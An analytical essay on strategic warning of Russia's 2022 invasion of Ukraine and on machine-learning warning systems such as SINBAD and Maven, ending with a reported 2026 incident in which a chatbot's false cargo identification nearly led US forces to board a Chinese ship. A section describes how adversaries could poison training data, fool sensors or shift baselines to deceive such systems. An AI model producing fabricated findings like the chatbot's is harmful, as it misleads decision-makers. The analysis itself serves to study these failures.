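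French analysts were right that an invasion would bring Russia heavy losses. Gustafson and colleagues cite an American estimate of 300,000 Russian casualties by August 2023, including 120,000 dead. But the French wrongly assumed that Putin saw the likely losses as they did. American analysts predicted the attack but expected Kyiv to fall quickly, and overrating the Russian army may have made an invasion seem more plausible to them. Had they known how badly the first weeks would go for Russia, they might have found the French argument more persuasive.

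Germany's position was closer to the American one than it later appeared. In late January 2022 the head of its foreign intelligence service, Bruno Kahl, said that Russia was prepared to attack but that the decision had "not yet been made". The CIA was reporting the same thing that month. Washington responded to the uncertainty by planning for the worst case, while Kahl, who was in Ukraine when the invasion began, had reportedly told CIA director William Burns just beforehand that it would not happen.

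The sceptics had also seen less of the evidence. The United States and Britain shared their conclusions but held back most of the raw intelligence to protect their sources, and several allies remembered the false claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003. The evidence the sceptics did have was mostly of troops and supplies, which a bluff explained well enough.

Ukraine's military and political leaders disagreed about the threat. In November the head of military intelligence, Kyrylo Budanov, predicted an attack in January or February. According to a Jamestown Foundation article, the chief of the general staff said that month that forces on the border had not increased. The article noted that Yelnya was more than 160 miles away. Zelensky thought an invasion would be irrational and feared that talk of war would ruin the economy before any fighting began. Gustafson and colleagues put the estimated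 cost of the scare at more than $15 billion. The commander-in-chief, Valery Zaluzhny, wanted to mobilise faster but met political resistance.

Ukrainian planners also expected the main attack in Donbas, the eastern region where Ukraine had been fighting Russian-backed forces since 2014, so they saw the Russian troops north of Kyiv as a diversion, too few to take the city. As a result, Russian forces outnumbered the defenders in the north by 12 to 1 when the invasion began.

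### Ukraine asks for an explanation

In January, Russia announced that it was sending troops from its far east to Belarus for joint war games (Isachenkov, 2022, *Russia moves more troops westward amid Ukraine tensions*). The exercise, called Allied Resolve, was due to run from 10 to 20 February. The Economist's *Ukraine and Russia* called it hastily announced and more likely a cover for troop movements. NATO thought up to 30,000 Russian troops might be taking part, while Estonian intelligence put the number in Belarus at about 20,000.

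Ukraine tried to test the explanation through the Vienna Document, a military transparency agreement that lets members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) ask one another to explain unusual military activity. On 11 February, the foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, asked Russia to state the purpose, exact location and end dates of its activities, and the units and types of equipment involved. Russia had 48 hours to reply, according to Interfax-Ukraine. Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia had already made a similar request to Belarus, which "went nowhere", according to Defense News (2022).

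Russia missed the deadline to reply under the Vienna Document. Ukraine then requested a meeting with Russia and all other OSCE members, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine requests OSCE meeting over Russia's military build-up*. Russia sent a letter on 14 February, which Ukraine rejected as late and lacking in substance, according to Suspilne. The next day, the Russian delegation called Ukraine's request groundless because Russia was holding scheduled exercises and doing nothing unusual, according to TASS's *Ukraine’s request for consultations under Vienna Document groundless — Russia*. Ukraine's statement to the OSCE records that Russia did not attend the consultations on 16 February or a joint meeting of two OSCE bodies on 18 February. Lithuania told members that the procedure could be effective only if the responding state engaged with it.

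Russia's refusal to answer was weak evidence of an attack, because a government that only wanted to keep its neighbours frightened would also refuse. The end date of the Allied Resolve exercise was more useful, because anyone could check whether the troops left. The exercise was due to end on 20 February, but the Russian troops stayed in Belarus. This gave only four days' notice before they crossed into Ukraine.

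### What software contributed

Published accounts credit the warning to people, intercepts and satellites. Jones mentions no automated system in describing the October briefing, though classified software may have helped to sort the material. Project Maven, the Pentagon's main effort to use AI in war, began in 2017. The Kyiv Independent, summarising a New York Times report, describes the full-scale invasion as Maven's first test in a conventional war between two armies. Lieutenant General Christopher Donahue said of the war that "this became our laboratory", but he was referring to the fighting, and the article does not credit Maven with predicting the invasion.

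The best-documented automated contribution came from Google Maps' automated traffic estimates. *Satellite warriors*, in Photonics Focus, describes how Jeffrey Lewis and colleagues at the Middlebury Institute used radar satellite images to watch Russian camps. On 23 February 2022 they saw armoured vehicles lined up on a road near Belgorod. Earlier, the vehicles had been parked as if for a long stay. A colleague found a TikTok video of the vehicles. The researchers then checked Google Maps and found a traffic jam at about 3.30 a.m. on the road from Belgorod to the border.

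Lewis pointed out that a random traffic jam in Russia means nothing. This one mattered because the researchers already knew that an armoured unit was there. Google's software could not recognise an attack, and the jam consisted of ordinary traffic held up at roadblocks. The jam helped the researchers work out the timing of an invasion they already expected, a few hours before it began.

The same article quotes executives from two satellite companies, Maxar and BlackSky, on how their AI systems combine images with other data. The executives were describing their own products after the invasion, and they are not quoted as saying that the systems predicted it. Maxar's Scott Herman conceded that the industry had not yet reached the "holy grail of insight", a system that understands the context of what it sees.

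### Would an image model have told spring from winter?

In December 2021, a model trained on satellite images probably would not have recognised the winter build-up as more dangerous than the spring one. Russia had fewer troops near Ukraine than in spring, and similar amounts of equipment. The spring images had also looked threatening to people who studied them. In April 2021 the Conflict Intelligence Team, a group of open-source investigators, called the Russian posture around Voronezh "rather offensive than defensive" while stressing that an invasion was not certain.

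The equipment Russia left behind in spring stayed for months, so a model that kept updating its baseline could have classified it as normal. The Congressional Research Service noted in December that the size of the build-up depended on what analysts took to be Russia's normal presence. Janes' *Russia builds up forces on Ukrainian border* argued that the apparently new build-up was a continuation of the spring one. A model would have detected this by comparing December with the previous January, but not by comparing it with August.

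By mid-February 2022, a model could have distinguished the two build-ups. Russia had many more battalion tactical groups in place and a large force in Belarus, where *New Satellite Images Indicate Ongoing Russian Military Buildup on Ukraine Border* (The Moscow Times, 2022) reported field hospitals at two sites. But French analysts had seen the build-up too, and a model that scored it as unusual would not have helped them judge whether it was a bluff.

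Commercial satellite images could not show whether the Russian force was growing. When Russia said in mid-February 2022 that it was withdrawing troops, Maxar's images showed some equipment leaving and other equipment arriving, Ynetnews reported. American officials said Russia had added as many as 7,000 troops, but commercial satellites could not confirm such a figure or show whether and when an invasion would come, according to a wire report in The Himalayan Times.

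The clearest visual difference appeared in the last few days before the invasion. Maxar's images of 20 February showed troops and armour leaving their bases for forests and fields 9 to 19 miles from the border, according to AFP's *Images show new Russian troop deployments near Ukraine* (2022). A model that could distinguish parked vehicles from vehicles lined up to move could have raised an alarm then, which would have left enough time to disperse aircraft but not to equip an army.

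An earlier clue was publicly available in October, when the vehicles from Pogonovo went to Yelnya instead of Siberia. Besides examining images, someone had to identify the units, partly from social media videos, and compare their movements with what Shoigu had promised in April. Software could do much of that work by recording every official statement about when troops will leave and checking it against later sightings.

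Suppose an army breaks such a promise nine times in ten before an attack and one time in five otherwise. A broken promise would then have a likelihood ratio of 4.5 and would raise the estimated chance of attack from 5% to about 19%, enough to justify a closer look. Intelligence on secret invasion planning, which satellites could not have photographed, would raise the estimate to about 83% if it were 20 times as likely before an attack as before a bluff and independent of the broken promise.

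The spring 2021 build-up is one of the cases ending without an attack that developers should label "unknown" in any training data. No public evidence shows whether Putin considered attacking that spring, and The Intercept reports that American intelligence saw the partial withdrawal as a way for Russia to mobilise faster later.

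## Machine-learning warning systems in use

Since Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, NATO has acquired two systems that automate part of the work of warning. SINBAD looks for changes in satellite images, and the Maven Smart System combines many kinds of military data on one platform. American forces had earlier used a program called Raven Sentry to predict Taliban attacks in Afghanistan and had run a series of experiments in automated early warning. Public descriptions of these systems give a lot of detail about speed and coverage but very little about errors.

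### From a picture to a probability

Most warning systems based on machine learning follow similar steps. For example, a satellite might photograph a garrison every morning. A detection model, trained on hand-labelled images, finds and counts the vehicles in each picture. Software builds a baseline from these counts and flags any new count that is too far from it. Analysts or software then combine the flag with other sources, such as radio traffic or ship positions, a step known as fusion. Finally, a person or a model estimates the chance of an attack.

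Suppose a garrison usually holds about 120 vehicles, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the daily ups and downs) of 15. One morning the count is 180, four standard deviations above normal. If the counts follow a bell curve, a count that high would occur on about one ordinary morning in 30,000. This is very strong evidence of something unusual, but not necessarily of an attack, because an exercise that brings in 60 vehicles would produce the same count and the same flag.

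Software that compares a vehicle count with a baseline cannot distinguish an exercise from an attack, because both raise the count above the baseline. This is true even when the count and the baseline are accurate. Data fusion can separate the two only by adding evidence that an exercise would not explain, and the final estimate then requires a record of how often such evidence has preceded attacks. No such record exists for a pre-emptive nuclear strike, so Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) conclude in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that machine learning could at best show that some behaviour was outside the norm.

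The number of flags also depends on how many sites the system watches. With a threshold of three standard deviations, one quiet site would set off a false flag on about one morning in 740. A system watching 500 such sites would raise about 250 false flags a year, even if nobody held an exercise or planned an attack. The true number would probably be higher, because weekends, weather and deliveries make real counts depart from a bell curve.

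Developers must also choose how far back the baseline reaches. An average of the last 90 days adapts to lasting changes, which limits the number of flags, but a rival can exploit it by building up slowly. If the garrison gains one vehicle every two days, the count stays about 23 above the 90-day average, short of the 45 needed for a flag. After a year the garrison has grown from 120 vehicles to about 300, and the software has never flagged the growth. Comparing each count with the same date a year earlier would flag it after about three months. But a comparison with the previous year also reassured Israeli officers about the SIM cards in October 2023, so a sensible system would use both comparisons.

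### Raven Sentry

Raven Sentry predicted attacks by a real enemy. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), a joint report by an American think tank and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, cites it as evidence of what AI could do for forecasting. Press reports put its accuracy at 70%, which could mean that 70% of its warnings came true, that it foresaw 70% of the attacks, or that 70% of all its judgements were right, including judgements that no attack was coming. The third would be unimpressive. If attacks came on one day in five, a program that never predicted an attack would be right 80% of the time.

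Even on the most favourable reading, the program's accuracy would not carry over to a confrontation between large armies. Suppose that 70% of its warnings in Afghanistan came true, and that the chance of an attack there was already 1 in 5. The warnings would then have a likelihood ratio of about 9.3. On a quiet European border, where a build-up might have a 1 in 200 chance of preceding an attack, warnings with the same likelihood ratio would be right only 4.5% of the time.

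Afghanistan was also an easier place to train a warning program. The Taliban attacked often, so developers had many examples and soon found out whether a prediction was right. Unlike Egypt and Russia, the Taliban did not mass troops for announced exercises, so there was less activity that the program could mistake for attack preparations.

Balakrishnan and colleagues also mention Rhombus Power, an AI company that reportedly made accurate predictions of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The American and British governments predicted it too, and one success does not show how often the company's system would have warned of an attack during earlier Russian build-ups, such as the one in spring 2021. Balakrishnan and colleagues interviewed officials, academics and companies, and found that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. AI has improved a great deal since they published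 this in April 2025, but attacks by large armies are still rare.

### The American experiments

The Global Information Dominance Experiments began in December 2020 with a computer-based table-top exercise in which several American military commands tried out AI-generated early warnings of "peer-level threat movements". The phrase comes from U.S. Northern Command, which defends American territory. "Peer" is the Pentagon's term for rivals of similar strength, meaning Russia and China.

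The third experiment ran from 8 to 15 July 2021 and involved all 11 combatant commands, which run American operations around the world. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Exercise Tests DOD's Integrated Deterrence* (2021), the scenario involved a peer competitor and threats to supply routes such as the Panama Canal. The Watch (2021) describes three stages. One tested affordable ways of using data for rapid indications and warning, another dealt with deterrence and logistics, and in the last, real military units responded to simulated threats.

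General Glen VanHerck, who led Northern Command, explained the warning software with the example of a car park near a rival's site. The software learns how many cars are usually there and sends an alert when the number changes by more than a limit people have set. Someone then points a satellite at the place for a closer look. VanHerck says in Defense One's *AI Gives ‘Days of Advanced’ Warning in Recent NORTHCOM Networked Warfare Experiment* (2021) that this gives "days of advanced warning" where in the past an analyst might never have looked at the image.

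The car park outside a headquarters fills up for a command-post exercise just as it does for a war. Mistaking one for the other matters little if the alert only leads someone to aim a satellite, because that takes few resources and the rival may not notice. But VanHerck also wanted to use the extra days to position forces and send messages that would deter an attack, according to The War Zone's *The Pentagon Is Experimenting With Using Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The rival would see those forces move, and any warning system it had would flag them.

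VanHerck's claim about days of warning is an assessment of his own experiment, most of which is classified, and the official account gives no accuracy figures. The threats were also simulated. Such a test can show how quickly the software detects a scripted threat, but not how it would classify a rival's harmless exercises unless the script includes some, and the published descriptions mention none.

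The Pentagon's AI office and the Joint Chiefs of Staff later took over the experiments, and the sixth ran in June and July 2023, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. By July 2024 the Pentagon was also using the experiments to bring in companies' command-and-control tools, Albon (2024) reports in *Pentagon to expand industry pool for CJADC2 experimentation*.

### SINBAD

NATO's satellite project, SINBAD (Smart Indicators and Warning Broad Area Detection), has a narrower purpose. Its images come from the American company Planet Labs under a contract announced in June 2025. Breaking Defense's *Planet Labs inks ‘seven-figure’ deal with NATO for AI-enhanced surveillance capabilities* indicates that the price was modest. NATO Allied Command Transformation's factsheet *SINBAD* (2026) describes daily images covering Russian and Ukrainian territory and international waters. Software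 looks for changes at garrisons, ports, airfields and logistics sites and alerts users in real time. The project uses radar satellites as well as cameras, so it can collect data in different kinds of weather. NATO went from the idea to a working service in two months.

The system has more than nine years of historical data, which should reach back to about 2017, so it covers many Russian exercises, including Zapad in September 2021, and both build-ups around Ukraine. But it contains only one full-scale Russian invasion of a neighbour, because Russia attacked Georgia and seized Crimea before the archive begins. A model could learn from the archive what Russian garrisons looked like before February 2022, but with a single example it could not separate what is typical of an invasion from what was peculiar to that winter.

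Via Satellite's *Planet Wins New NATO Intelligence Deal* (2025) reports that Planet describes the service as a move from watching set targets to detecting anomalies over broad areas. A broad search might have picked up the vehicles at Yelnya in autumn 2021 without anyone choosing to look there. It also produces more false alarms. If the system in the earlier example watched 5,000 sites instead of 500, it would raise about 2,500 false alarms a year.

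*NATO’s Two Strategic Commands Help Field SINBAD to Assess Commercial Monitoring* (NATO Allied Command Transformation, 2026) describes SINBAD as still a pilot, meant to test how well a commercial service performs. NATO expects such monitoring to detect changes in logistics, supply movements and ports before more visible military activity starts. This is reasonable, but large exercises also begin with rail movements and fuel deliveries, so these changes alone do not distinguish an exercise from preparations for an attack. Daily images are better suited to checking after an exercise whether units and supplies leave when their government said they would.

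SINBAD also gives every NATO member the same pictures. Shared pictures would have done little to settle the allies' disagreement in early 2022, since all of them already knew about the troops.

### Maven

Maven is used for much more than warning. In April 2025 NATO's operational headquarters chose the Maven Smart System, made by the American data-analysis company Palantir, for military planning, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). NATO's version connects command systems across the alliance and can run AI models from several companies, including France's Mistral AI and America's Meta.

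NATO's Maven Smart System reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026). Some accounts date this to August, when the NATO Joint Warfare Centre published *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). The status means that the system met the requirements of NATO's operational command. NATO also cleared it for use on its classified network, but neither decision measures how often its warnings are right.

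NATO tested Maven in its own exercises over the preceding year. Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) says that some 550 people used it at the Joint Warfare Centre, which runs exercises for NATO headquarters. In the 2026 exercise Steadfast Deterrence, Maven automated part of the script and the opposing forces' responses. This helps train staff but reveals little about whether Maven could recognise a real Russian exercise, because the opponent in such a script is usually meant to fight.

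The best public description of Maven's warning role is second-hand. Petrov (2026), in *НАТО будет использовать Maven для отслеживания передвижения российских войск*, summarises a report in The Times for Vesti, the Russian state broadcaster's website. According to this summary, Maven is to show the position of forces on NATO's eastern flank, relay details of Russian movements, warn officials of worrying changes in Moscow's posture and identify targets for strikes. Start Magazine's *NATO embraces Palantir to monitor Russia* also describes Maven as a way to monitor the eastern flank, and adds that it is supposed to cut decision and reaction times from hours to minutes.

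A system that both warns and finds targets is hard for the other side to interpret. If Russian intelligence noticed heavier use of Maven, it could not easily tell whether NATO was watching Russian forces, choosing targets or training its staff. Maven is cleared for exercises as well as real missions, so a command-post exercise could increase traffic on the same platform NATO would use in a war.

The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Israel's failure to put the warning signs together on the night before 7 October 2023 is an argument for this kind of merger. But an error in a shared platform, such as a baseline that has come to treat a military build-up as normal, reaches everyone who uses it.

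### Russia and China

Much less is public about the Russian and Chinese equivalents. Horowitz and colleagues reported in 2019 that Russia had opened a National Defence Control Centre in Moscow in 2014, which combines information for conventional and nuclear operations, and was investing in AI partly to analyse the centre's data. They also reported that China was investing heavily in AI to help its forces recognise a disarming attack on their nuclear weapons and respond faster. Their account describes fears and investments, so it does not establish what either country uses in 2026 or how well it works.

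It reports that Chinese officials worried most about missing a surprise attack, because they doubted that their early-warning systems would detect one, while American officials worried first about false alarms. If this difference persists, Chinese developers would probably choose a lower alarm threshold. American exercises might then set off Chinese alarms much more often than Chinese exercises set off American ones, even if the software were equally good.

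### Ten indicators with one cause

Combining indicators, known as fusion, seems an obvious way to improve a weak warning. Suppose a system tracks ten indicators, such as rail traffic, fuel deliveries and cancelled leave, and each is twice as likely before an attack as otherwise. If all ten appear and the system treats each as separate evidence, the combined likelihood ratio is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which raises a 1 in 200 chance of attack to 84%.

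The multiplication is valid only if the indicators are independent. Suppose that all ten always appear before an attack, and that each appears in half of all harmless build-ups. If they were independent, all ten would appear together in only one harmless build-up in 1,024. But suppose that half of the harmless build-ups are large exercises, which always set off all ten. If one build-up in 200 precedes an attack, then all ten indicators appear in that build-up and in about 100 exercises. A build-up with all ten therefore has about a 1% chance of preceding an attack, the same as a build-up with any one of them.

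Real indicators fall somewhere between these extremes. The table shows how the result changes if the ten indicators form independent groups and all the indicators in a group appear together.

| Independent groups among the ten indicators | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 4 | 2.0% |
| 3 | 8 | 3.9% |
| 5 | 32 | 14% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 84% |

An analyst who mistakes two groups of indicators for ten separate indicators would report an 84% chance of attack when the true figure is 2%. The same error can arise when several sources repeat one observation. A program that only counts sources would count a photograph of tanks on a train, a news article about the photograph and a burst of online messages about the article as three sources.

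Developers can largely avoid counting related indicators as independent evidence. Exercises are common, so a team can measure how often the indicators appear together in them and weight the whole cluster as a single indicator. A model trained on all the indicators together can learn to do this if it has enough examples. The risk is greatest in simple scoring schemes that add points for each indicator, and in platforms that combine alerts from separate models whose developers never compared their inputs.

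A report of something exercises do not cause, such as the foreign power's worry about its citizens in Egypt in 1973, is more useful than another item from the same cluster. If such a report is 20 times as likely before an attack as during an exercise, it raises a 1% chance of attack to about 17%. A system that monitors only garrisons, railways and fuel would not receive it.

### Few attacks and changing exercises

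Balakrishnan and colleagues contrast forecasting conflict with forecasting the weather. Meteorologists have rich data, and even a rare cyclone is an extension of ordinary storms that they understand well. Wars do not develop from peace in such a regular way. Most collections of conflict data contain dozens or hundreds of samples at best. They estimate that a good general model of conflict would need tens of thousands of events. There have never been that many large invasions, so a collection of that size would have to include coups, riots and small insurgencies, which may reveal little about how a large army prepares to attack.

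The scarcity of invasions also makes a system hard to test. If developers hold back three invasions for testing, a model that catches only 37% of invasions would still catch all three about one time in twenty. A model that catches 74% would catch ten out of ten about as often. False alarms are easier to measure, so developers may be tempted to reduce them by raising the alert threshold, which could cause the system to miss an attack.

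Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest adding synthetic data and running simulations thousands of times to see how conflicts might start. This could help a model cope with unfamiliar combinations of events. But a simulated attack reflects its designers' expectations of an attack, so it is poor evidence about a rival with a different plan, as Egypt had in 1973.

Exercises are better documented, but commanders keep changing them because they want to learn something. An anomaly detector would flag an exercise that is larger than last year's or includes a new unit. Software trained on earlier years would have flagged Able Archer 83 because of its new procedures. It would not flag an attacker that repeated last year's exercise exactly until the attacker's troops did something different.

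### Deceiving the software

A rival can also mislead a system on purpose. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) reports on a study by the Atlantic Council, a think tank, with NATO's chief scientist. An adversary could poison the data that a model learns from, blind or fool its sensors, or flood it with noise. The report adds that victims may struggle to tell such interference from an ordinary malfunction. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies peace and conflict, warned in June 2025 that attacks on a model's integrity could cause critical errors in assessing threats.

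A rival can shift a baseline without hacking, as Egypt's yearly exercises showed. It could test its approach more systematically against software by moving some vehicles, watching whether NATO reacts, and adjusting the next movement. It could also set off alarms on purpose to wear down the people who answer them or to make a bluff more convincing.

Publicizing a warning system can deter an attack, but it can also help an adversary deceive the system. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads Allied Command Transformation, presented SINBAD as a message to Russia that "we see you", according to Militarnyi's *NATO increases satellite surveillance of Russia*. An attacker that expects NATO to see its preparations has less hope of surprise. But Russian planners can also learn from the public factsheet that the software watches garrisons, ports, airfields and logistics sites. Kunertova recommends that NATO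 keep its sensitive AI systems opaque to adversaries. NATO could do both by announcing that it is watching but keeping its thresholds, baselines and other sources secret.

### Earlier notice and faster reactions

Automated monitoring may be most useful when nothing unusual is happening. In 1984, American analysts made assumptions about Soviet units on which they had no information. Daily images of every garrison would replace some assumptions of this kind. Horowitz and colleagues argue that decision-support tools could reassure leaders that a rival is not planning an attack. Such tools could also make surprise attacks harder, which would reduce the incentive to strike first. American satellite information helped to calm India in 1987, which gives some support to the argument about reassurance.

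Software also has advantages over human analysts. Balakrishnan and colleagues note that analysts have little time, can process only some of the available material and may cling to their existing ideas. A program can compare this year's exercise with every earlier one in its archive and count the same way each day, which would have helped in October 1973.

The events of November 1983 suggest how better monitoring could make things worse. Leonard Perroots recommended against matching the Soviet alert partly because he knew so little. A modern system might have shown him aircraft standing ready across East Germany and Poland while NATO's exercise was still running. That more accurate picture would have given him a stronger case for raising the alert of American forces. To counter that, the software would also have needed to show that the exercise was the likely cause of the Soviet alert.

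Horowitz and colleagues describe a similar problem with nuclear forces. A country preparing a first strike may look much like one preparing to launch its missiles because it fears a strike would destroy them. According to SIPRI's 2025 paper, AI is good at puzzles, which means making sense of data, but worse at mysteries such as another state's intentions. Newer models may reason better about intentions, but no model can detect a decision that a leader has not yet made.

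The main disagreement is about time. VanHerck expects automated alerts to give commanders days to think, while SIPRI's researchers fear that AI will shorten the time for decisions and encourage overreaction. Both are possible, because an earlier alert and a faster response are separate changes. A headquarters that learns of a build-up five days sooner can use the time to check a second source or call the other side. If it responds within minutes, it decides when the evidence is weakest, since the signs that best distinguish an attack from an exercise arrive late.

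The wording of an alert can also push people towards acting. The Soviet system that Stanislav Petrov was monitoring in September 1983 displayed "launch" and "missile strike", although its satellite had detected only a flash of light. Horowitz and colleagues suggest reporting what the sensor measured, even though this adds a step of interpretation for the user. They also cite the 2003 Iraq war, when operators of American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft after trusting incorrect signals from their automated radar systems. The operators had the final say in both cases, so VanHerck's assurance that machines would not be making decisions is only a partial safeguard.

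An alert in this style about a build-up might read "180 vehicles, 60 above normal, announced exercise ends on 20 February". The chance of attack would appear in a separate estimate, along with its base rate.

NATO could use the SINBAD pilot to measure one of the missing numbers, how often the software flags exercises. If its staff recorded every alert, whether Russia had announced an exercise at that site, and what the troops did next, commanders would have a false-alarm rate within a few years to weigh against new warnings. Staff could also test whether alerts that arrive together have a common cause. They could not use these records to measure how often the system misses an attack.

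## The false AI report about a Chinese ship, 2026

Warning software such as SINBAD flags a change, and people decide what it means. In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence analyst left that decision to a chatbot, which wrongly identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst's report circulated in the US military, which prepared to board the ship. Aircraft were already in the air when officials discovered the mistake.

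This is one of the few public cases in which an armed force nearly acted on a language model's error, though the ship had nothing to do with an exercise. The case is detailed enough to follow from the first input to the cancelled operation.

### Four anonymous sources

CNN broke the story on 18 September 2026. Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026) relied on four unnamed people familiar with the episode. According to CNN's text, which Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces at length, all four described plans to intercept the ship, but only two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it. One of those two and another source said that military aircraft were in the air. The most quoted words, that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war", come from a single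 person.

Other news organisations repeated this account within a day or two without adding their own witnesses, so the many articles about the incident amount to one piece of evidence. The table shows the sequence of events they describe.

| Stage | What happened | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Input | An analyst enters information about the ship's cargo | Why the analyst was looking at this ship |
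| Analysis | A chatbot misidentifies the cargo | Which chatbot it was, and what the ship was really carrying |
| Drafting | The analyst uses AI again to write a standard report | Whether the report expressed any doubt or mentioned AI |
| Circulation | The report goes out across the US military | Who reviewed it first, if anyone did |
| Response | Forces prepare to board, and aircraft take off | Who gave the orders, and how much time had passed |
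| Check | Officials find the error and call off the operation | What made them look |

Four people agreed on the outline, which is probably right. The claim about war is harder to judge. In 1993, the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in the Saudi port of Dammam and found none. China demanded an apology and did not get one, but the two countries did not come close to fighting. An armed boarding in the middle of a war would have been much more dangerous than a search in port, and China's navy is far stronger now. Even so, a furious protest was probably more likely than a war.

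### Where the error entered

The fullest retelling of CNN's account, Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), places the analyst at US Special Operations Command, which oversees units such as the Navy SEALs. The analyst started with information from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's manifest, the list of goods on board. The chatbot combined this with open sources and secret signals intelligence from government databases.

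CNN's sources blame the chatbot, but the error could have happened in several ways. The manifest may have been vague, since cargo lists describe goods briefly and a pump or a length of special steel can be meant for an ordinary factory or for a uranium enrichment plant. The chatbot may have known too little to tell the difference and guessed. Or it may have joined two true facts that did not belong together, such as an intercepted conversation about nuclear equipment and a ship that was not carrying any. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) quotes the technology site Ars Technica, which called the error a hallucination, the usual word for something a language model makes up. That term fits a guess better than the other two explanations, but nobody outside the military can tell which is right.

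It also matters little whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones.

Even a good chatbot would make this kind of mistake regularly if analysts gave it enough manifests. Suppose one cargo in 10,000 contains nuclear parts, and the chatbot recognises 95% of those but also flags 1% of harmless cargoes. Fewer than 1% of the cargoes it flagged would contain nuclear parts. But if other intelligence had already raised suspicions about the ship, and one in 100 ships under that sort of suspicion carried nuclear parts, a flag would be right about half the time. The published accounts don't explain why the analyst was looking at this ship, so a reader can't judge which figure is closer.

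### What the standard format added

The analyst then used AI to put the finding into the standard format of an official intelligence report, which military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. The new format added no evidence and gave readers little sign of where the finding had come from. Officials learned that AI had produced the report only when they examined it just before the operation.

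Until recently, a properly written report took a trained person some hours, so the format was weak evidence that someone had thought about the contents. Suppose 95% of carefully checked findings used to reach readers in the proper format, but only 20% of careless ones. The format then had a likelihood ratio of 4.75 in favor of careful checking. Once a chatbot can format any finding in seconds, careless findings are as likely as careful ones to have the proper format. The ratio falls to 1, and readers can no longer use the format as evidence of care.

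Rewriting can also change the content. If an analyst's notes said that an item on the manifest could be used in a uranium centrifuge, a model writing in the brisk style of an intelligence report might state that the ship was carrying centrifuge parts. The military has not published the report, so outsiders cannot tell whether this happened.

The AI researcher Heidy Khlaaf described the general problem on Democracy Now! in August 2026, a month before CNN's story. She was talking about targeting systems, in which different algorithms are "chained together, each with their own pitfalls", and each one builds on the output of the last. She added that people tend to accept such recommendations without corroborating them, an automation bias that researchers have also studied in experiments. The analyst's process had only two steps, but the second relied on whatever the first produced.

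### The checks that were missing

The analyst could have gone back to the people in Hawaii who supplied the cargo information, or asked a nuclear materials specialist to review it. A colleague could have traced each claim to its source before the report went out. If anyone took any of these steps, they did not catch the error.

The error was harder to notice because the work was spread across commands. The data came from a command in the Pacific, the analyst worked for Special Operations Command, and the ship was in the Middle East, where Central Command is responsible for American forces. Officers planning the boarding probably had no direct contact with whoever had collected the information, and they could not assume that the report had met their own standards. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports that officials told CNN that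 different parts of the government use different AI tools under different orders and safety standards.

The defence department was pushing for speed. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, published a strategy that aims to give AI models to all three million of the department's military and civilian staff, at every classification level. He promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". Some barriers should be removed, but a second reader who delays an urgent report by an hour can also look like one. There is no direct evidence that the strategy affected this analyst.

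Checks also fail without chatbots. In late February, an American missile hit a school in Iran and killed an estimated 120 children. Many critics suspected AI, but *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former officials and others familiar with the bombing campaign blamed people. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, investigators found that the military had missed a note from an intelligence analyst and that its systems did not share information. In the school strike, correct information did not reach the people who needed it, whereas the false report about the ship reached everyone. Better links between systems would have helped get the correct information through, but might have spread the false report faster.

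### What stopped the boarding

Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and learned that the analyst had written it with AI, then that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The Jerusalem Post credits the analyst with this discovery, but CNN's own text credits the officials. The difference matters because the analyst had already trusted the chatbot twice, so someone else was more likely to doubt it.

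If the officials were following a routine that applies before every boarding, the military has a last safeguard that worked, though uncomfortably late. If the false report was caught only because one of them happened to be curious, the next one may get through. The American board that reviewed the 1983 decision not to match the Soviet alert called it fortuitous, even though it turned out well.

In either case, the planned boarding prompted the check. Most intelligence reports never lead to an operation, so nobody examines them this closely. They go into databases and shape later judgements. If the false report stayed in the databases that such chatbots search, another analyst's chatbot could treat it as confirmation, just as the KGB's headquarters took its own London station's reports as fresh evidence. The published accounts do not mention whether the military withdrew the false report.

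### The response in Washington and China

The Pentagon and the Pacific special operations command did not respond to CNN. Central Command did not immediately answer AFP either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Their silence is weak support for the story, since the Pentagon often refuses to discuss secret operations whether or not a report about them is true. Ynet's article also covers a congressional investigation, but that investigation concerns how F-35 fighter parts reached Hong Kong.

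Much of the immediate American reaction came from journalists and former officials. Raw Story's *‘Truly alarming’: Backlash erupts after false report ‘almost started a war’* (2026) quotes Patty Nieberg, a reporter on military affairs, who thought the danger was people "too lazy to check" what an algorithm had made up. That is a bit harsh, since officials did eventually check, and the readers who had not done so earlier probably didn't know an algorithm was involved.

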